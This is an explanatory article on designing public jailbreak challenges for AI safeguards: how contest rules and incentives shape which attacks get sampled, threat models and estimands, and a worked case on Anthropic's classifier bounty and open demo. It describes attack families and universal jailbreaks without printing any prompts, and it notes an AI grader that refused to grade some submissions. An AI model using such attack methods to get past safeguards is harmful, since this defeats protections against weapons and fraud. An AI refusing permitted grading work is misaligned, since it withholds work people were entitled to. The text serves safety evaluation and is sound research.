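# Designing public jailbreak challenges and judging whether their attacks represent real misuse

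## What a public jailbreak challenge is, and what it samples

In a public jailbreak challenge, a company or institute invites outsiders to break an AI model's safeguards under published rules. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from helping someone make a weapon, run a fraud or harass a stranger, and a challenge is one way to test how well they work. Organisers count the successful attacks and often cite the count as evidence about safety. The quality of that evidence depends on which attacks participants try, and organisers determine much of this in advance, sometimes unintentionally.

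A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should have blocked. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard (the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime or self-harm) from the attack (the mechanism used to get the harmful answer). The two vary independently, since an attacker can use the same role-play to ask about a weapon or request hate speech. Attacks that share a mechanism form an attack family. Families include role-play, encoding (disguising the wording of a request), and splitting a forbidden task into parts that look harmless individually.

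A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on all, or a stated large share, of a set of forbidden requests. Organisers set that share differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, requires detailed answers to all eight target questions. The research nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A strategy that succeeded on seven of eight questions would therefore count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

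An attempt is one submission to the defended system, and a campaign is all the attempts one attacker or team makes towards one goal, each informed by the last. An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of goals, and the two can differ widely. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a contest platform. Just under 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved about 49% of the challenges they took up.

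### The layers under test

A developer can put several defences between an attacker and a harmful answer. The model itself is trained to refuse. Classifiers are separate programs that read the incoming message or the outgoing reply and stop the exchange if either looks dangerous. Account monitoring lets the provider track what one customer does across many conversations and suspend the account.

A challenge result applies only to the defenses that were active during the challenge. Maple and colleagues distinguish bare models from "guardrailed" systems, which add outside controls, and expect the guardrailed systems to resist attacks better. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a contest platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the public Arena offers only guardrailed versions, while the company's private arenas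 sometimes give a model without its guardrails to vetted participants who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

Account monitoring is difficult to include in a public challenge because the organiser is inviting people to do what would normally get them suspended. If the organiser leaves every account open to collect more attempts, the challenge no longer tests this defence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) retains some outside supervision by requiring a winning prompt to get its answers without triggering moderation.

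An attack channel is the route by which an attacker's text or data reaches the model. It can be the chat message, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), a file or a web page. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a page or post that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Contests now often include this as well as the older task of attacking a chatbot directly in conversation.

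### Contests, demos, bounties and benchmarks

Contests rank people against each other on tasks the organiser has chosen. They descend from the "capture the flag" competitions of computer security. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) describes these as events where teams solve puzzles, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, give participants only 25 minutes with a model before they rotate to the next, and rank them by the number of tasks they complete. Three judges vote on each submission.

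An open demo is less structured. The developer puts a defended system on a public page and lets anyone try to jailbreak it, as Anthropic did in February 2025. A bounty pays for a particular kind of finding, and the organiser may admit only approved applicants. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme took applications and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get all five of its biology questions answered. These forms overlap, and many contests pay prizes similar to bounties.

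A fixed benchmark involves no outside attackers. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attack techniques. The rise in unsafe answers measures how much the attacks weaken a model. Because every model faces the same requests and the same grader (the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded), another team with access to the materials can repeat the test and compare models fairly. However, the benchmark's attacks do not change when a model refuses, as they would in a contest where a person reads the refusal and tries something else.

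In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, says a main reason for holding contests is that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target. (Red-teaming is attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its flaws.) In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker for Gray Swan went further and warned that good scores on static benchmarks can give a false sense of security. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to those benchmarks, but the technical point holds regardless.

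In practice, one kind of test supplies material for the other. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public contests supply the attacks for its benchmarks. FAR.AI's leaderboard is somewhere between the two. Its staff collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model.

### From prompt-hacking games to standing programmes

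The early public exercises were games. Mulla and colleagues name Hack-a-Prompt, a 2023 competition, as a forerunner of their platform, Crucible. In August 2023, the hacker convention DEF CON held a public exercise on models from several developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines it as one of six cases. Crucible, from the security company Dreadnode, was collecting attacks by February 2024 and hosted events at Black Hat and in Singapore that year. Gray Swan held its first contest in September and October 2024 and went on to build a lasting platform for such contests. Anthropic's demo followed in February 2025. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge on AI agents (Gray Swan, 2025).

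Developers then began running more of these programmes under their own names. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025, followed in August by a contest on the data-science site Kaggle for the company's two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In September two security platforms, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran the ten-day event that Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) describe in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks across its products. Its GPT-5.5 biology bounty opened in April with a closing date, and in July OpenAI (2026) made it an ongoing private programme. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October. The company also sets weekly tasks in its *Proving Ground*, and by December it had counted 19 public challenges.

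### Why nobody drew the sample at random

Participants in a public jailbreak challenge submit whatever attacks they like within the rules, so nobody knows how likely a given kind of attack is to appear, and some kinds have no chance of appearing. A polling firm can draw names from a register so that each voter has a known chance of selection, but the organiser of a challenge has no register of attacks to draw from.

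A challenge's rules are the first filter on which attacks appear in its logs, even when those rules are sensible for running an event. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered one product, Codex Desktop, and asked for one prompt that would work from a clean chat. This excluded attacks that gradually overcome a model's refusals over forty messages or spread a task over several accounts. GSMA's 25-minute sessions leave little room for methods that take a weekend to prepare.

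The sample also depends on who takes part. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has since shrunk as the work has become more technical. Participants also differ widely in effort. The median user of Crucible made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the whole data set, so a tally of attempts on that platform heavily reflects one person's habits. Only about 5% of users automated their attacks, so a criminal group that scripts everything would be quite unlike the typical participant.

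Some volunteers are not attacking at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts queries only from participants who had more than 5% of theirs refused by the classifiers, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This filter is reasonable, but it could also drop the queries of an attacker skilled enough to avoid refusals from the start.

Prizes also affect what the remaining participants choose to attack. Cuevas and colleagues cite earlier research on software bounties in which hunters flocked to new programmes and favoured high payouts and easy bugs. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds doing AI red-teaming under time pressure similarly tended to stay with the risk areas where harmful output came easily, so harder areas may have gone untested. Different prizes distort behaviour in different ways. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a security contest that was meant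 to reward quiet intrusions into a computer network, but whose prizes sometimes led players to pursue the winning objectives at the expense of stealth.

Many AI contests pay for novelty. The Kaggle contest had a $500,000 prize pool for flaws nobody had reported before. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that this put the emphasis on new flaws rather than familiar problems such as harmful misinformation. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* likewise advertises that participants have an incentive to find "what's novel". A fraudster has no such incentive, because reusing an old trick that still works takes less effort than finding a new one. Real misuse therefore probably contains a lot of old tricks.

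A large sample does not fix any of these problems. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest drew 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people. A dataset that large can measure the success rate within the contest very precisely, but it still lacks any attack that the rules excluded or that no participant chose to try.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Organisers and critics both argue about whether a challenge's attacks are "representative", and they often mean different things by it.

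One meaning of "representative" is that the sample has the same mix of attacks as the deployed product receives. If seven in ten attacks on the product use role-play, about seven in ten in the sample should too. This is the sense that matters for estimating a rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity in some wider population. They want the tester to define that population first, by specifying what counts as success, which harmful requests are included and how often they occur, and what the attacker can use. Without that definition, a figure such as "4% of attacks succeeded" describes only the exercise.

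Coverage is the share of attack families found in real use that appear at least once in the sample. Maple and colleagues use "representative" in roughly this sense, although their list of families comes from research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They include at least one attack from each of eight categories but acknowledge that they do not cover all seventeen of the finer mechanisms within those categories. They implement twelve attacks and assign each to a single mechanism, so they cover at most twelve of the seventeen, or 71%. Since the same collection covers all eight categories, readers need to know how finely the families were divided before they can interpret a coverage figure.

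People also call a sample of attacks representative when they mean that its attacks are at least as good as those real attackers would bring. CAISI makes this kind of claim when it values contests for showing what "dedicated adversaries can find". The claim needs checking for each contest, because a contest collects only the skill that its volunteers have and choose to use. A single working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as an "existence proof" in that sense. The result is harder to interpret when no attack works, because it is reassuring only if the attackers were good.

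A sample can easily have one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose a chatbot's provider knows every real attack made on it last month. The provider holds a contest that allows one message per conversation, and skilled entrants spend days on their entries. The provider then tests all the real and contest attacks on the same ten forbidden requests. For simplicity, assume that attacks from the same source and family are equally successful.

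| Attack family | Share of real attacks | Share of contest attacks | Requests answered per real attack | Requests answered per contest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Encoding | 20% | 90% | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Splitting a task over several messages | 10% | 0% | 4 of 10 | none collected |

The contest passes on strength, since its weakest attacks get six answers and the best real ones get four. Its mix is badly off, with encoding making up 90% of the sample but 20% of real attacks. It covers only two of the three attack families, because its one-message rule excluded splitting, which spreads a task over several messages. On average, the contest's attacks succeed on 69% of requests and the real ones on 15%, so a provider who quoted the 69% as the risk from everyday misuse would overstate it more than fourfold. The provider could also fix every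 weakness the contest exposed without making splitting, the most effective real attack, any less effective.

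## Deciding what the challenge is meant to show

An organiser should write down the claim that the challenge will test before drafting the rules. The provider in the example above could not have corrected its 69% figure afterwards, because the one-message rule had excluded the most effective real attack. Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of AI red-teaming was often vague, and that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that broad aims would produce more varied attacks, but this did not always happen.

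A challenge can list its purposes without specifying what its results are meant to show. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists four purposes: to find universal jailbreaks in systems under the company's ASL-3 protections (a stricter tier of safeguards), to assess the safeguards continuously, to test whether its monitoring detects vulnerabilities, and to encourage people to report public jailbreaks through one channel. One confirmed report would show that a universal jailbreak exists. To assess how well the safeguards work, however, the company also has to choose what to measure, such as the hours an attacker needs or the share of requests the model answers.

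### Four claims and what each one needs

Organisers mostly want to make one of four claims, and each needs a different kind of representativeness.

| Claim | Same mix of attacks as real use? | Coverage of real attack families? | Attackers as strong as real ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break exists | No | No | No |
| A break costs at least so much | No | Yes, especially of cheap routes | Yes, or stronger |
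| System A is safer than system B | Yes, unless one system does better against every family | Yes | Yes, and equally strong against both systems |
| Real attacks succeed at rate x | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no stronger |

An existence claim is that some input gets this system to give a forbidden answer. A single confirmed success proves it, even if every other attack fails, the attacker is unusually gifted, or no criminal would bother with the method. The organiser only has to check that the answer was harmful and that the participant attacked the system named in the claim. But the success shows little else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that it does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

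A developer might claim that a certain kind of attacker needs at least, for example, 40 hours to get usable answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could support such a claim. Experts first compile harmful requests that represent the path to some large-scale harm. Members of a red team then try to get those requests answered, and the developer plots the hours each member spends against the number of requests fulfilled. Partial answers count as fractions between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Red-team members keep their accounts even when they do something that would normally get them banned, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the provider's identity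 checks.

The resulting figure is a lower bound on the effort real attackers need only if the red team is at least as good as they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red team members to be more competent, on average, than the novices the safeguards must stop, with comparable resources and strong incentives. They define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Because the claim concerns the easiest route, the contest doesn't have to reproduce the usual mix of attacks, but it does have to allow the easy routes open to real attackers. If the rules forbid one, such as spreading a task over several accounts, a real attack may take less effort than any in the contest's logs.

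A bound in hours also needs a comparison with attackers' patience. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examines defences for machine-learning classifiers, holds that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nobody gives up over nine seconds, but many people might give up over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues put this into a formula for the expected yearly harm:

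*harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of serious attempts at the harm per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people will persist. Safeguards delay success. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes five useful requests a day and needs 100, which takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would have quit after a month never reaches it. To find the harm the AI system adds, the developer subtracts the harm expected if nobody had released it. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so it is mainly useful for showing which estimates a cost claim depends on.

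Claims about how much effort a jailbreak takes also go out of date, because once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker only has to find the post. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working after release and letting it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that acts within a month would have time to respond. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

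Errors in measuring two systems often do not cancel out when the systems are compared. A contest can rank them in the wrong order if its mix of attacks differs from the mix in real misuse. Suppose system A gives harmful answers to 5% of role-play attacks and 40% of encoding attacks, while system B gives them to 15% and 10%. If nine in ten contest entries use encoding and the rest use role-play, the overall rates are 36.5% for A and 10.5% for B. If four in five real attacks use role-play and the rest use encoding, the rates are 12% for A and 14% for B, which reverses the ranking. An organiser who does not know the real mix can still compare the systems if one does better against every family of attacks, because then no mix can reverse the order. This argument fails if real attackers use a family that the contest did not include, or if participants worked harder on one system than on the other.

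The claim that real attacks succeed at a certain rate is the hardest to support, because that rate is an average that depends on how often each kind of attack occurs. It is also the only claim for which very skilled participants are a disadvantage, because they push the measured rate above the real one.

### Turning the claim into a quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to state such claims exactly. They compare jailbreak testing to a medical trial, which uses survival among its own patients to estimate survival among future patients. The quantity a measurement is meant to estimate, here survival among future patients, is called the estimand.

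To define the estimand of a jailbreak test, the tester writes down a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- The success criterion, *s*, defines which responses count as harmful for a given request. It is the verdict an ideal expert would reach, for example on whether a response breaks the provider's policy.
- The distribution of goals, *D*, says which harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one.
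- The conditions, *C*, include the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The tester must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. For one attempt with the plain request, the estimand is

*α = P[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D*

where *P* is a request and *L(P)* is the system's response to it. In words, this is the probability that the system responds harmfully to a request picked at random from those attackers make.

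Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, where one succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. With 392 tries, a request that yields a harmful answer 1% of the time will yield at least one about 98% of the time, so the gap may largely reflect the number of tries.

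Measurement validity means that the measured rate accurately estimates the estimand. A real test replaces the ideal criterion with a fallible grader and the full distribution of goals with a finite list of requests, and either substitution can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly have broken the rules for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on that list is therefore weak evidence about safety. The choice of requests can also distort comparisons between types of harm, because the requests about one type may be easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if the requests for each type follow the distribution in real users' conversations.

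In a laboratory test, the researchers choose the attack method, so they can treat it as fixed in the threat model. In a public challenge, the participants choose it, so the result depends on who takes part. A threat model for a challenge therefore needs a fourth part, a distribution *A* over attackers and the attack families they use. This extends the threat model in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper. The organiser should specify *A* together with the goals, because people who want scam letters probably differ in skill and persistence from people who want a weapon.

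The four claims differ in how they depend on *A*. A rate claim averages over *A*, so the organiser has to know the whole distribution. A cost claim concerns the attackers in *A* who would get through at the lowest cost. A comparison needs the same *A* for both systems. An existence claim needs no distribution, since it concerns one attack that has already happened.

### The real-world success rate

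For a rate claim, the organiser can divide real attacks into families and add up their contributions:

*R = Σ w_f × p_f*

Here *w_f* is the share of real attacks that belong to family *f*, *p_f* is the success rate of real attacks in that family, and the sum runs over all families. In the earlier chatbot example, role-play contributes 7% (70% × 10%), encoding 4% (20% × 20%), and splitting 4% (10% × 40%), for a total of 15%.

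For a rate claim, both the mix of attacks and their success rates must reflect real use. If the provider in that example used the real shares but kept the contest's success rates, role-play and encoding alone would bring the estimate to 56%, because the contestants were much better at both than real attackers. The missing family would add between 0 and 10 percentage points.

The mix of attacks matters more when the families' success rates differ more. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the conversations from one red-teaming challenge into seven attack families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51% of the conversations, but this imbalance mattered less because the families' success rates ranged only from 9.4% of conversations for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning. If those rates also held in real use, any mix of the seven would give an overall rate between these two figures.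 Changing the mix could at most nearly double that rate, while in the chatbot example the real families' rates differed fourfold. Attacks that relied mainly on ready-made, machine-optimised triggers fell outside the seven families and succeeded more often than any of them, so the range would not hold for attackers who use such tools heavily.

### Counting attacks or counting harm

The formula treats every attack as equally important, whether the attacker wants an insulting poem or help making a pathogen. An organiser who cares about harm can weight each attack by severity, which changes the target population (the attacks the organiser wants to draw a conclusion about). Because severity depends largely on what the attacker is asking for, the organiser first has to divide the families further by goal.

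Suppose that out of 1,000 real attacks, 990 seek scam messages and succeed 10% of the time, while 10 seek help with a weapon and succeed 2% of the time. Counted equally, the attacks succeed 9.9% of the time, and almost all the successes are scams. Now suppose the organiser judges a weapon request to be 1,000 times as serious as a scam. Weapon requests then carry 91% of the weight, and the weighted success rate is 2.7%. This rate is the share of the potential harm that gets through, so its being lower does not mean the system is safer. Weapon requests account for two thirds of the harm that gets through. A contest that collected only scam attempts would have close to the right sample for estimating the unweighted rate, but it would be nearly useless for estimating the weighted one.

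The weights are judgements, and they can determine the result. If a weapon request were 100 times as serious as a scam, rather than 1,000 times, weapon requests would account for about 17% of the harm that gets through, and the organiser might reasonably spend most of the budget on scams.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total puts it in one of five bands, from 0 to 4. Each band is "several times" more serious than the one below, which is too vague to give an organiser exact weights. A jailbreak's rating can also change over time. One that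 got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would rate as severe then but zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Weighting attacks by severity cannot make an unrepresentative mix representative. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports a severity-adjusted success rate from 3,312 single-message tests on three commercial models. Its researchers designed the 13 attack techniques to probe particular layers of defence, so the adjusted rate does not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

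### Does only the strongest attacker matter?

Some people would reject averages altogether for catastrophic misuse, because one success could kill thousands of people even if most attackers fail. A capable group will choose its best method, so the failures of a thousand less skilled people reveal almost nothing about that group's chances. Anyone can also copy a universal jailbreak once its inventor shares it, so the weakest attackers may soon have the strongest attacker's method. On this view, an organiser should recruit the best attackers available, give them generous resources, and ignore the mix of attackers. IAPS (2024), a think tank, took a similar position when it advised the US standards agency NIST to red-team for catastrophic misuse by realistically simulating well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries.

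This is a good argument for recruiting strong attackers, but a weaker one for reporting only the best attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 variants of one encoding attack on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Against the most resistant model, the best variant succeeded on 17 requests, but the 36 variants together succeeded on 43, so a defender who looked only at the best variant would have missed 26 vulnerable requests. They accept that the best result is a meaningful measure of threat and want testers to report it alongside the average and the combined total. Their evidence comes from automated attacks on small models, but a human attacker can also switch methods when one fails.

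Even when the harm would be catastrophic, the strongest attacker is not always the one who matters most. Clymer and colleagues built their example around large-scale harm but chose novices as the people to stop, because they assumed the model could push the risk past the limit only by helping novices. An expert who can already cause the harm may gain little from a chatbot. This depends on the hazard and the model, so the organiser needs evidence for it before leaving skilled attackers out.

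Organizers also risk preparing for attackers who rarely appear. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six of the attacks they examined were relevant in practice, but academic studies often gave the attacker information that real attackers seldom have. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real intruder had evaded detection with gradients (information from inside the model about how to change an input). That earlier work considered simple changes that need no knowledge of the model the most practical attacks. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, since anyone can query a public chatbot repeatedly, while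 intrusion detectors are not open to outsiders. Skilled attackers may also leave less evidence.

Safeguards must also work against common misuse by people with little skill. Fraud and harassment cause harm through volume, and a provider that puts all its effort into stopping one sophisticated attack may leave an old role-play trick working for thousands of people. The worst-case approach suits hazards where a single success would be catastrophic, provided the organiser states how much skill, time and money the worst case includes. For high-volume harms, the average over real attacks is more useful. A provider that faces both should report two figures, since a single combined score would not show which problem it has.

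### A one-page specification

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, which threat actors they have in mind, and what they are assuming. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red-teaming adds the acceptable level of risk and whether participants' resources match those of the real adversary. The form below combines these points with the threat model above. Its example, an invented claim about how long an attack takes, refers to a share of novices because the fastest attacker's time would depend on how many people tried.

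| Entry | What the organiser writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence with a number in it, where the claim has one | Fewer than 1 in 20 novices could get usable answers to eight of our ten questions within 40 hours |
| Decision | What will happen if the evidence supports the claim, and if it does not | Release the model widely, or keep it with approved customers |
| System | The model version, the active defences, and any difference from the public product | Release version with both classifiers; no account bans during the challenge |
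| Success criterion | What a harmful answer must contain, and who settles disputes | As useful as the unprotected model's answer, in the view of two biologists |
| Goals | The requests, where they come from, and how often each occurs | Ten steps on one path to harm, chosen by outside experts |
| Attackers | Who they are, with their skill, money and patience | People with no laboratory training and less than $30,000 |
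| Attack families and channels | Those in real use, and any that the rules exclude | All known families through chat and files; no use of several accounts |
| Weighting | By frequency, by severity, or none, with the source of the weights | None, because the claim concerns cheap routes, not usual ones |
| Conditions | The time, attempts, tools and feedback that participants get | 40 hours each, unlimited attempts, any public tool |
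| Estimand | The exact quantity, and whether it counts attempts, goals or people | Share of such novices who would reach eight answers within 40 hours |
| Representativeness | Which kinds the claim needs, and the evidence for each | Strength: participants have broken similar systems. Coverage: a separate test of using several accounts |
| Failure | The result that would leave the claim unsupported | 1 in 20 participants or more reach eight answers in time |
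| Expiry | The date or event after which the claim lapses | Six months, a new model version, or a published universal jailbreak |

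## A worked case: Anthropic's closed bounty and open demo

Anthropic tested the same kind of defence in a closed bounty and an open demo, under very different rules. The bounty's 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak over two months, but someone in the February 2025 demo found one within about a week.

The defence is called Constitutional Classifiers, after its "constitution", a written list of rules for which content to allow and which to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write many example prompts and replies from this list. They then trained one classifier for messages and another for replies on these examples. The second classifier can cut a reply off partway.

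### The closed bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne and received 800 applications. It used Claude 3 Opus to score applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. It then invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic described the defence to them and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The goal was to find a single jailbreak that would get all ten answered. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions its jailbreak got answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 overall.

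To grade the answers, the researchers collected replies from a version of the model without safeguards and turned them into a list of key facts for each question. A language model then counted how many of those facts a submitted answer contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average reply from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

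Participants filed 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail of an unprotected reply, and nine got more than six answered. When the researchers required full detail, the best report got five questions answered, and the best participant got six across all of their reports.

This result is less impressive because the prototype was very strict. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak.

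One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable for a test of the classifiers alone, but a claim about the whole system would have to include it, since a real attacker would not care which component failed.

Many participants also did better against the grader than against the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly reworded the questions into harmless-looking ones or elicited very long answers that earned points through volume. When they ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% got a harmful answer, probably because the rewording had changed what the questions meant. With both classifiers active, the figure was 0.5%. Quoting only the 0.5% would credit the classifiers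 with stopping many prompts that would have failed without them.

Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for the bounty is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated a mean of 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using self-reported hours from 69 participants, and warn that people may have overstated their time.

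### The open demo

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a public page where anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question related to chemical weapons, and an automated grader judged the model's answers. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), originally offered no prizes, but on the third day the company added $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

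Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a two-person team, did on the sixth and seventh. According to The Decoder (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced on 9 February that someone had cleared every level. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, he said, but one entrant did before the demo ended.

Anthropic had to judge which winning entries were universal. It accepted one and called a second borderline, because the second entry's author had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially rework the prompt for some other questions. The other two winners combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had offered.

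The most successful attack families were encoding, role-play, swapping dangerous words for harmless ones, and prompt injection. Anthropic had also tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that no single technique got answers to all ten of the test's questions. Demo participants could adjust their attacks after each failure, and one found a universal jailbreak, probably against the same or a very similar system.

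### Who counts as a participant

Anthropic published two sets of participation figures for the demo. The figures in the main text of its announcement include only people who passed at least one question. A footnote gives the figures for all participants.

| | Everyone who tried | People who passed at least one question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,960 | 339 |
| Chats | More than 800,000 | More than 300,000 |
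| Estimated hours | More than 10,000 | About 3,700 |
| Share who passed all eight levels | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| Share with a universal jailbreak | 0.007% | 0.3% |

Anthropic used the filter to see how the system held up against people with jailbreaking experience. The 339 users it kept averaged nearly 900 chats and 11 hours each, while everyone else averaged about 37 chats and less than half an hour. However, the filter selects people by their results, so it removes someone who spent a whole weekend failing at the first question and keeps a beginner who got lucky. It also makes the pass rate on the first question 100% by definition, although only 2.4% of all users passed it.

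The bounty's filter selected participants mainly by effort. They counted as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, whether or not they got any answers. So it is misleading to compare the bounty's 183 people, or their hours, with the demo's 339. The demo's smaller figures also circulate without an explanation of the filter. For example, HackerOne reports "339 participants" without mentioning the other 13,621.

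### The grader's errors

The demo's grader was also a Claude model. Anthropic prompted it to compare each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and decide whether the two shared enough detail. When the company reviewed the records, it found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. About 1% of the refused submissions for that question would have passed with a better grading procedure. Across the whole demo, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome.

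Most of the affected users ran the grader again. Anthropic also corrected the errors and regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. The errors probably did not change the main result, although someone might have given up after a wrongly refused submission at the fourth question.

Anthropic's published review barely covers the opposite error, where a grader passes an answer that would be useless to an attacker. This was a serious problem in the bounty. If it was also common in the demo, the count of people who passed the early levels is too high. Such errors matter less for the final result, because Anthropic examined the winning jailbreaks when deciding which were universal.

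### How the demo differed from real misuse

Anthropic listed two differences between the demo and a real attack that it said made the demo easier to beat. The grader gave participants quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough. A person trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which takes far more time and skill. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo. On a live product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the defence when it found a weakness.

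There were other differences, and some of them probably made the system look safer than it would be in real use.

| Difference | How it could affect the result | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Published question list | Participants could tailor a jailbreak to eight known questions, while a real project raises new questions as it goes on | Overstates the risk |
| Permission to attack | Participants who followed the rules had less reason to fear a ban or an investigation, so they could try more often and more openly | Overstates the risk |
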